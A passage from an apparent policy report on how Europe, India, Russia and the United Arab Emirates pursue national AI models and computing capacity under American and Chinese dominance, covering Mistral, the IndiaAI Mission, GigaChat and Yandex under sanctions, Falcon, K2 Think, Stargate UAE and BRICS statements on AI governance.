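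### Whether Europe needs its own frontier models

The leaders who met in Paris disagree about what the money is for. Macron wants Europe to compete at the frontier. Von der Leyen accepts that Europe has fallen behind in large models and sees its chance in the next stage, when AI moves from screens into factories, vehicles and hospitals. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that she argued Europe has only 5% of the world's computing capacity but a great deal of engineering knowledge and specialised industrial data. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said Europeans should stop lamenting that they are behind and look to the next frontier, which he thinks will be AI in industry.

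Some evidence supports them. Stanford's yearly survey counted 59 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe (counting Britain). That year 37% of EU businesses used AI, compared with 66% in Finland. The rest of Europe would probably gain more by catching up with Finland than from a slightly better French model, and companies could catch up using existing models.

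Mensch made the opposite case on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay called "Build or surrender". He called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that Europe did the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides what it costs, what customers may use it for and which versions stay available. He later said that applications built on American or Chinese models would leave Europe with "leftovers" and a large trade deficit.

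Mensch's company sells the alternative he recommends, but Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, makes a similar argument. He says that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

The argument is strongest against closed models. It is weaker against open ones, because a European company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it without paying a fee for each request. But the company still depends on a foreign laboratory for the next version, as Mensch's view implies, and could be stuck with an ageing model if China stopped publishing its best weights. The harm would depend on how quickly Europe could start training again. A team that has just trained Large 4 could carry on, but if Europe had given up training models, it would need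 years to rebuild the expertise. This is probably the best reason to keep a company like Mistral going, even if other companies' models are better.

For now, price puts European models at a disadvantage. Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, has switched to cheaper models, and most companies will probably make similar choices as long as several suppliers compete. That competition also limits what foreign suppliers can charge. Mensch's warning about prices would come true only if most suppliers disappeared, agreed on prices or came under government restrictions.

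An industrial strategy that assumes access to foreign frontier models is vulnerable to restrictions on that access, particularly in defence and cybersecurity. Von der Leyen said in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology in the past year, so Europe should invest where dependence is most dangerous. Anthropic's June suspension was one such restriction.

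The two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. The Commission-backed Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's funding round, and Mistral earns money from the industrial uses that von der Leyen favours. It has bought Emmi AI, an Austrian company that turns physical simulations into AI models, and is working with Airbus on aircraft and with BMW on vehicle design.

The main conflict is over the next €50 billion. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run in 2028 will cost about twice what Mistral raised in its record round. Europe would have to pay for a bigger run every year to stay at the frontier. A cheaper option may be to build models like Large 4, which Mistral built with 8 megawatts of chips. It is far behind the leaders but useful for much office and industrial work. A few hundred megawatts would probably be enough to keep such a fallback up to date. Europe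 needs the full gigawatt only if it wants to compete for first place, or if the most important tasks, such as defending against cyberattacks, require the best model.

### American chips in a French model

Mistral also depends on American hardware. Nvidia designed the chips used for both Large 3 and Large 4 and co-owns Campus AI. Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) puts its planned investment in Europe at almost $10 billion. By Huang's figures, Nvidia would receive about €30 billion for each gigawatt of computing capacity built in Europe, so an American company would benefit most from a plan to reduce dependence on the United States.

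American rules have so far favoured France. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let it keep buying chips freely, but the rule also showed how easily Washington could sort countries into groups with different access. Losing access to chips would be less abrupt than losing access to a model, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working, and so would any model running on them. France would feel the loss when it next expanded its computing capacity, so it would have months or years to negotiate or find another supplier.

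The chip design centre in the Paris declaration won't soon change this. The companies want chips for robots, vehicles and factories. Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces* notes that the declaration gives no site or capacity for a new chip factory. Europe would still need a foreign company to make the chips, most likely TSMC in Taiwan.

Europe has bargaining power because chipmakers in the United States and East Asia can't produce the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. But the United States also has influence over ASML. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict what the company can sell to Chinese customers and which of their machines it can service. France and the Netherlands oppose the bill.

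## India: national models and a place between the two leaders

The Indian government has arranged access to more than ten times as many AI chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, but India's best model is much weaker than Mistral's. Indian ministers mostly want to spread the use of AI in farming, health care and schools, and they treat national models as insurance. India also buys American chips, chairs BRICS in 2026 and tries not to depend entirely on either the United States or China.

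### How the IndiaAI Mission pays for chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion, over five years. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44% of the budget is for computing power, 19% for building models and another 19% for financing startups.

The government rents most of the chips. Data-centre companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, bid the lowest hourly price they would accept for each type of chip. Approved Indian users apply for time, and the government pays part of the bill. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports an average winning bid of about 115 rupees an hour, and around 140 for an H100. After the subsidy, users pay an average of 65 rupees an hour,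 or about $0.72. That is roughly a third of the global average, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*.

The mission began with a target of 10,000 chips. Financial Express reports that companies had made more than 38,000 available by December 2025 and more than 45,000 by June 2026. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) still gave the figure as 38,000 in October, and cited a government estimate that a new tender for 10,000 chips would bring the total above 50,000. All of these totals are far below the 100,000 that Abhishek Singh, who runs the mission, predicted for the end of 2026. The count includes both H100s and much weaker chips, so it is only a rough guide to computing power.

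Spending has been slow. The government spent 0.19 billion rupees in the first financial year, cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion, and allotted 10 billion for the third. Even if it spends both budgets in full, it will have used about 18% of the total funding by March 2027, three years into a five-year plan.

In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a better-funded "AI Mission 2.0" within five to six months. The government does not seem to have approved it, and the October tender was still part of the original mission. The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment* describes the first phase as a $70 billion investment in computing infrastructure. That is more than 60 times the mission's budget, so nearly all of it must come from companies building their own data centres.

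### Chips without enough customers

A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours by August. Running around the clock, 38,000 chips would use that up in ten days. The total probably leaves out some of the time given to model builders, since Sarvam's training cluster alone would use it up in about three months. But Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of the chips sit unused.

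The research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in Financial Express, blames weak demand. India's large IT companies serve clients in many countries and prefer global cloud providers. Few Indian startups train models, and they are short of money. They raised $1.3 billion last year, 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding.

Sarvam nevertheless put users of its chatbot, Indus, on a waiting list in February because it had too little computing capacity. Cheap chips don't solve this shortage for a company that earns little or nothing from each additional user.

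The government now plans to guarantee companies in the latest round up to five years of use for their chips. Of the 10,000 chips in that round, it wants 3,000 for itself and will open the other 7,000 to bidding. At 115 rupees an hour for each chip, using those 7,000 for five years would cost about 35 billion rupees, three-quarters of the mission's computing budget. The guarantee would reduce the risk to investors by making taxpayers pay for any chips that stayed idle.

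Officials also want the companies to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 limits that market, because an Indian data centre that rented more than a small cluster to Chinese companies could lose its supply of unlicensed chips.

### The models

The government received more than 500 proposals for national models. It chose 12 teams to build large models and later backed eight smaller language models. Their results vary a lot.

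| Model | Developer | Parameters (used per token) | How it was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 106 billion (10.3 billion) | from scratch, in India |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | from scratch, in India |
| Param2 | BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | probably from scratch |
| EKA-1 | Soket AI | 26 billion | apparently from scratch |
| Dhīr 5B | ZenteiQ | 5 billion | from scratch, on Google's chips |
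| Varya (video) | Avataar AI | not known | adapted from an Alibaba model |

Much of this comes from Agarwal and Jain's 2026 paper, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Both work at the government agency that runs India's digital identity system. They found that ten of the 12 teams had published no usable results in the areas surveyed. They caution that a team without published scores may still have a working model, but the government has little public evidence of what it paid for.

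Several teams have also built much smaller models than they planned. Soket AI planned a model with 120 billion parameters, according to Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI*, and the Indian magazine Swarajya reported that BharatGen planned models with up to a trillion. Soket AI's EKA-1, which the government presented in November 2026, was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Even if it uses all its parameters for every token, training took at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 two years earlier.

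### Distance from the frontier

Sarvam 105B is the only large Indian model with broad test results. It scores 90.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems. Leading developers no longer report these tests because nearly every strong model does well on them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Sarvam reports 78.7%, against 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% in late 2024, so Sarvam reached this level on the test a little over a year after OpenAI.

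The gap is larger on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Sarvam 105B scores 11.2% when it can use tools such as web search. Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%, and Inkling, an American open-weight model, scores 46%.

Independent testing in April 2026 also placed Sarvam 105B below open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis gave it 18 points, against 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 27 for Mistral Small 4. It completed only 1.5% of a set of hard command-line tasks and often gave wrong answers when it should have given none. It did better on some office tasks, beating GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of similar size with a higher overall score.

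A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain these results. NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector* puts Sarvam's training cluster at more than 4,096 H100s, about two-fifths as powerful as the one Mistral used for Large 4. Sarvam also has less experience than Mistral. Its previous model was an adapted version of Mistral Small, so the 2026 models were a large step.

### Indian languages

The clearest purpose of India's national models is to work in Indian languages, but there is very little text to train them on. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by researchers at Nvidia and the Indian group AI4Bharat, compares two widely used public collections of web text. One has more than 14 trillion English words, and its multilingual counterpart has 11 billion Hindi words, less than a thousandth as many. The researchers therefore translated English documents into 22 Indian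 languages, producing 2.8 trillion tokens. They used Google's Gemma 4 for the 12 languages with the most resources, so American technology helped create the training data for future Indian models. Translated text can teach a model subjects such as chemistry in these languages, but it adds little about the regions where they are spoken.

Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reported that the models launched in February beat global rivals on Indian-language tests. *IndicDBBench* (2026), a narrower independent test, gives less reason for confidence. It measures whether a model can turn an ordinary question into a correct database query. Sarvam 105B succeeded on 20% of the tasks in English and averaged 13% across five Indian languages. That 7-point drop is slightly larger than the 6.5-point drop for GPT-5.6 Luna, which isn't built specially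 for India. Sarvam may do better in conversation or translation, but its training hasn't made it equally good in Hindi and English.

### Whether India wants to reach the frontier

India's budget suggests that it isn't trying to build frontier models. The IndiaAI Mission has about $215 million over five years for all its model builders, apart from the computing subsidy. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost more than twice that. The government's Economic Survey for 2026 recommends "frugal AI", which Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) describes as putting efficient applications ahead of frontier models that need a lot of computing power.

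Vaishnaw said in November that India was focused on becoming "the application capital of the world", according to ABP Live's *AI डेवलपमेंट पर अश्विनी वैष्णव का बड़ा बयान* (2026). S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at his ministry, recommended the new Soket AI and ZenteiQ models for secure sites with no internet connection. A small model suits such sites because an organisation can run it on modest hardware and no foreign supplier can switch it off.

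This is a sensible use of a small budget. Its weakness is cybersecurity, where India would need a model close to the best to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a better model does.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. This was a diplomatic success for India, because the Americans and the British had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration contains only voluntary commitments and is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, training for workers and scientific cooperation.

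Safety remained on the agenda in a weaker form. The declaration supports secure and trustworthy AI and an optional shared collection of tools and good practice. Leading companies promised to share information on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises are useful to India, but they don't limit the development of dangerous systems. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States would almost certainly not have signed a stricter text.

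The IndiaAI Mission sets aside 0.2% of its budget, a little over $2 million, for "Safe & Trusted AI". In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules that would cover safety and security, but said industry would have to do most of the regulating.

### Ties to Washington and Beijing

India joined the American-led Pax Silica at the summit it hosted. In 2026 it also agreed a trade framework with the United States that covers AI chips. ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA* reports that India intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. India's computing capacity depends heavily on the American chip designer Nvidia. Sunil Gupta, who runs Yotta, told CNBC that most of the Indian models launched at the summit were trained on Nvidia chips in Yotta's data centres, and that the company owns 60% to 70%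 of India's AI chips.

The government wants to reduce this dependence. It has ordered a 1.1-exaflop computer of its own for a site in Delhi, equivalent to roughly 550 to 1,100 H100s depending on how the supplier measures capacity. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that officials are also finalising a plan for an Indian AI chip. Vaishnaw expects the chip to be useful at first for running models, which is easier than training them.

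As chair of BRICS, India hosted the group's summit in New Delhi in September 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned there that turning technology and critical minerals into weapons could hold back shared progress. Jagran's *चीन-अमेरिका के बीच AI वॉर*, a Hindi news report, interprets this as a message to both the United States and China, probably correctly, since the former restricts exports of chips and the latter exports of rare earths. At the same summit, Xi Jinping offered to lead an open-source AI community for BRICS. An editorial in The Hindu, summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, describes India's approach as a middle path that avoids protests against American-led models.

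The middle path is harder to follow when India chooses software. Krishnan warned in October that closed foreign models may send Indian data abroad and learn from it, and he called for a "judicious mix" to preserve strategic autonomy, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. India is therefore turning to open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. Running one on Indian machines keeps the data at home, but India would still depend on China, with which it has a border dispute, for the next version. Avataar AI, one of the government's chosen teams, has already accepted that trade-off by building its video model from Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

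### Whether a large market gives India bargaining power

India has 1.4 billion people, and American companies want them as customers. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have offered their tools free or cheaply to millions of Indians, according to Vietnam Star, which reproduces CNBC's reporting. India's government controls entry to this market, so it could ask for something in return for access, even without a frontier model. It has shown it is willing to shut out a foreign technology company. It banned TikTok in 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, although the app had around 200 million users in India.

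India seems to have this influence when it deals with companies. Companies competing for Indian users have offered them low prices, and the market also attracts data centres. Google and the Adani Group plan to invest $15 billion in a site in Andhra Pradesh, according to Enki AI.

India's value as a market did not protect it in June 2026, when Anthropic had to disconnect its Indian customers despite a strong commercial interest in keeping them. Companies can lobby Washington on India's behalf, but they may lose on matters of national security.

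Users who pay nothing also give India less influence than its population suggests. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) shows how little Indian capital matters to the industry so far. Carrying out a threat to ban American AI services would also hurt India, because its IT companies would lose tools they use to serve foreign clients, and the best replacements would be Chinese. When India banned TikTok, by contrast, users could move to Instagram and YouTube the same day.

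India may have more influence as a buyer. The $500 billion trade framework gives American exporters of aircraft, fuel and chips a reason to oppose restrictions on India. The United States did not add India when it added other countries to its chip-licensing list in November, but there is no proof that the purchases secured this treatment.

A national model could also improve India's position without being the best, because a foreign supplier couldn't charge much more than its extra quality is worth. This works only if Indian ministries and companies are willing to switch. Sarvam's results in Indian languages will probably matter more for this than how far it trails Claude or GPT overall.

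## Russia and the United Arab Emirates: one cut off from American chips, one supplied with them

Russia and the United Arab Emirates both belong to BRICS, and both governments want their countries to build AI as well as use it, but they have very different access to chips. Russia's best-known AI supercomputers run on Nvidia chips from 2020, bought before sanctions, while Abu Dhabi is building a data centre with room for about 100,000 new ones. Yet Artificial Analysis ranks neither country's models above Mistral's.

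### Putin's remark and the current Russian strategy

On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, according to AIwire's *Putin* (2017). Russia was not close to leading the field, so he was probably worried about another country's lead, though people often quote his first remark as a statement of Russian ambition.

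Putin said on 26 November 2026 that having the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He was speaking at a Moscow conference organised by Sber, the state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's two main AI developers. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the rising cost of the most advanced models and the risk to banks that lend for them. Kahl makes a similar argument about the United States and China, so Putin's claim isn't absurd. But he has an obvious reason to say that the best models matter less, because Russian companies can't buy the best chips.

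Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in October 2019, with targets for 2030, and revised it in February 2024. One goal is for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to the economy by 2030, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). In November 2025 Putin ordered a new body to run the effort, because the existing centre under the digital ministry lacked the authority to do so. He now wants to extend the strategy to 2036 and add a national action plan, with most of the emphasis on using AI throughout the economy.

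Putin still wants Russian models. In April 2026 he asked for models that were "globally competitive" with "a maximal level of sovereignty", according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. In November he warned against letting someone press a button and make everything stop working. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that he gave the departure of Russia's foreign partners as an example. European politicians feared the same thing after the June suspension, but Russia has already been cut off.

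### What counts as a Russian model

A law that Putin signed in July 2026 defines a large foundation model as a program with at least 1 billion parameters that performs many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The size requirement is very low, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1,600 times that many.

The law creates two categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national". According to RIA Novosti, the state news agency, a sovereign model must come from a Russian company that controls it at every stage, can reproduce it and hosts it in Russian data centres. A national model also needs a Russian developer but can include foreign components released under an open licence. Developers in both categories can get state support and train on data from government systems, but they must show that their models comply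 with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The government can require state bodies to use only these models in sensitive systems.

None of the reported criteria requires Russian chips, so a model could qualify as sovereign while running entirely on American hardware that reached Russia through a third country.

The looser category probably exists because Russian companies already depend on foreign open-weight models. Many run Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models on their own servers. Rosneft, an oil company with close ties to the Kremlin, said it was technically unfeasible to rely only on models that Russian companies had developed and trained. It cited a lack of computing infrastructure and suitable Russian-language data, according to *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, a report by the Czech television channel ČT24.

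### GigaChat and Yandex's models

Sber's GigaChat and the models of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, share the domestic market. Reports differ on how much they depend on foreign models. A columnist for the regional agency Tatar-inform writes that Sber built GigaChat from scratch on its own architecture, while ČT24 reports that both companies trained their models with the help of Western and Chinese ones.

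Much of the disagreement is about what "from scratch" means. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in November 2025, without starting from anyone else's weights. But the model, a mixture of experts that uses 36 billion of its 702 billion parameters for each token, closely follows the design of DeepSeek V3. Yandex started YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and then continued the training itself. A model built that way could be "national" under the new law, but it would be hard to call it "sovereign".

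Putin's main objection to foreign models is that they spread foreign values. In November he cited research on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated training data. Researchers found the effect mainly when both models started from the same base. A Russian model that was built on Qwen and learned from Qwen's outputs would therefore be more exposed than one Sber trained from scratch.

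Sber estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA. This is hard to believe, because DeepSeek has far better hardware and estimates its own lag to be only a few months shorter. Sber may be comparing results on older public tests or in Russian, where its models would look better.

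### How sanctions limit Russian computing power

German Gref, who runs Sber, said in September 2026 that the difficulty of buying modern chips was the biggest reason for Russia's lag. CNA reports that Sber's most advanced working supercomputer, Christofari Neo, uses Nvidia's A100, the chip that came before the H100. Christofari Neo ranks 167th in the world, and Yandex's strongest machine, which uses the same chip, ranks 101st.

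The three supercomputers Yandex presented in 2021 had a total of 3,776 A100s. An A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100, so they equal roughly 1,200 H100s. The Indian company Sarvam trained its models on more than three times that. Sber and Yandex may have bought undisclosed chips since then, so their published machines give only a minimum for their computing power.

American chips still reach Russia. The IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that they come by indirect routes and at a high price, from sellers who have to be persuaded to risk sanctions. These routes might supply a few hundred chips at a time, but they are a poor way to get the thousands of identical chips a large training run needs.

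Sber is also in talks to buy Chinese chips, but developers around the world write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to adapt it for other chips. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's second-in-command, called CUDA an even bigger problem than the shortage of chips. Chinese laboratories are short of chips too, so Russia would be competing with them for Huawei's output, even though it belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated.

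The war has made the shortage worse. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit the data centres that house all three Yandex supercomputers, and on 14 October they hit Sber's site at Balakovo, where Russia's largest supercomputer is due to start work in 2027. Neither company has said whether the drones damaged any supercomputers. Balakovo gets its electricity from a nuclear power plant next door, and Putin has ordered more nuclear plants for AI, so electricity is not Russia's main problem. Russia might need years to replace a hall full of lost chips, whereas an American company can order more.

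### Falcon and K2 Think

The Emirates began building large models early. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter open-weight model. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. Falcon scored 68.7 on the open-model leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at 67.4.

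Training the Emirates' Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens). DeepSeek used slightly less 15 months later to train V3, a far better model. The Emirates had enough computing power for a leading open model in 2023, but DeepSeek had better methods and data.

The institute has since concentrated on smaller models. It reports that Falcon H1R, released in January 2026 with 7 billion parameters, scores 88.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. This is impressive for a model that fits on a laptop. But the questions had been public for almost two years, and mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to improve through reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show that Falcon is near the frontier.

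K2 Think comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and G42, the country's main AI company. The first version, from September 2025, had 32 billion parameters. Its developers reported 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.1% on GPQA Diamond, somewhat below Sarvam 105B's later score. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the developers' comparison of it with larger models. They found that some of the test questions were in K2 Think's training data. They also found that the developers had let it make three attempts and used another model to help pick the best answer, while its competitors had only one attempt.

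The first K2 Think also started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same Chinese model that Yandex used. Russia was under American sanctions and the UAE had just promised Washington to cut its AI ties with China, yet developers in both countries found that Alibaba's free model was the best starting point. The university built the second version, released in January 2026, on its own 70-billion-parameter model.

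### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Everything beyond that phase "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In August, Khazna, the company building the data centres, said it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). At the end of October, it was still unclear how much of the work was finished and whether any capacity was running. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the first phase as 500 megawatts, but the two buildings match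 the 200-megawatt figure.

200 megawatts would run around 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That is 26 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, and they would have about 200 times the computing power of Yandex's three published machines.

The cost of Stargate UAE is uncertain. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said that it would be more than $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, takes this to mean the whole 5 gigawatts. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is much more plausible. Even that is well below Jensen Huang's price for a gigawatt, so the figure may leave out some of the chips.

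Electricity is the Emirates' main advantage, though the campus would strain their grid. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the whole campus would use a quarter of national consumption. State companies are building a solar and battery plant that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Because the state plans the power stations and much of the demand, it can build faster than an American developer waiting years for a grid connection.

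Stargate UAE's location has become a bigger problem. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces named the Stargate campus as a possible target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirati government was revising its plans, and four of them said it would probably spread the campus over several sites. Some facilities may go underground. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Spreading out the chips would protect them but make the largest training runs harder, because these work best when the chips are close together.

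### Who controls the chips

G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. According to press reports, about a fifth of the chips imported under the 2025 agreement would go to G42 and the rest to American companies working in the Emirates. Foreign companies would therefore own most of the computing power in the country.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to G42 itself, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The first shipment had arrived by May 2026. Ata reports in *Al Otaiba* that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the two countries jointly oversee the safeguards. Reuters reports that the Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Washington eased chip purchases further in July 2026, but its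 November rule on remote access also covers data centres in Abu Dhabi.

Within those limits, the campus is meant to serve foreign customers as well as Emirati ones. Al Otaiba says it could reach about half the world's population. He has also ruled out looking for other suppliers, saying in May, "We are not hedging," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

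The government is becoming more dependent on American models too. On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The state oil company will use OpenAI's software to plan production, and Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use it to assess investments. The Abu Dhabi government is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI can process, beginning with those on food imports. The UAE's own models, Falcon and K2 Think, would be an obvious fallback for this work.

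### Emirati money abroad

Besides the Emirati pledge at the Paris summit, Abu Dhabi has stakes in the American Stargate and French Campus AI projects through its fund MGX. In November 2026, funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

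Al Otaiba says the Emirates plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, across all industries. That is more than three times the assets Mubadala manages, about $385 billion according to UA.News. The total probably includes money that would have gone to the United States anyway, and some of it may never be invested.

These investments give the UAE influence but not control. American companies that need Emirati capital have a reason to argue in Washington for a steady supply of chips to the UAE. MGX's stake in the French campus also gives it data centre capacity far from Iranian missiles. But those data centres will use Nvidia chips too, so the stake spreads the military risk without reducing the UAE's dependence on the United States.

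Russia can find the money for a large cluster, but no legal supplier will sell it the best chips, so it works with old chips and Chinese models. Because it has already lost access, Washington has little left to threaten it with. The Emirates, by contrast, get the best hardware as long as they keep to American terms, and they have more to lose each year as they build more of their economy on that hardware.

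### What each could do if the leaders stopped

If the United States and China stopped training stronger models but left existing chips and published weights alone, Russia could download models such as V4-Pro and adapt them for its own use, including for the military. It would struggle to train stronger ones. If Yandex's three machines survived the drone attacks, they would need about 80 days to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, and about eight months for a run the size of V4-Pro's. These estimates assume that the machines do nothing else and run at 40% of their theoretical speed. Russia can't make comparable chips, and a pause would not make smuggled ones easier to get.

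The Emirates would have much better hardware. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 could perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of V4-Pro's training run, in three or four days. The full 200 megawatts could do it in just over a day, so a run ten times larger would take less than two weeks. Falcon's record makes it doubtful that Emirati researchers could use this hardware to build a frontier model, though they could hire people from laboratories that had stopped.

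They would also need American consent. The United States could make a pause a condition of further chip sales, and OpenAI and Oracle could refuse to run the training. Abu Dhabi could defy them by seizing the chips, which would keep working for several years. But it would then lose its supplier of new chips and models, and perhaps the military protection of the United States, whose troops are based next to the campus.

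## The BRICS summits, China's AI organisation and the American supply-chain group

Russia and the United Arab Emirates both belong to BRICS, but Russia can't legally buy American chips, while the Emirates has built its economic plans around them. Similar differences exist across the group. BRICS leaders agree that more countries should have access to AI, but they have built very little of it together. China and the United States have each started a group of their own, and countries not firmly aligned with either are trying to belong to both.

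### The Rio statement of July 2025

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 and issued a separate statement on AI. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, lists it as the first of three special documents planned for the summit.

In their *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the BRICS leaders mainly demand access to AI. They assert that every country has the right to develop AI as well as use it, and they want cooperation on access to the technology and its "critical components". They don't name the United States, but chips are the most critical component and American export controls are the main legal barrier to buying them. They also want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with a real say for developing countries.

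The leaders encourage open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government can keep its best models closed without breaking the commitment. They also ask for fair payment to copyright holders, which could raise the cost of training the free models they hope for.

The statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which the leaders call for a "prudent approach" and for ethical research that helps to speed up economic growth. They warn that a few actors could control AGI, deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) later made a similar complaint about AI in general. The leaders' statement does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

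The leaders also say in the statement that they want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" and countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks". Diplomats could build on those phrases, but the leaders set no limit on how capable a model may become. Their guidelines cover only non-military uses, which leaves out much of what governments fear from a rival's AI.

The emphasis on access could hinder a pause. One way to enforce a pause is to restrict the supply of advanced chips, but the Rio statement asks countries to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains.

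### The New Delhi declaration

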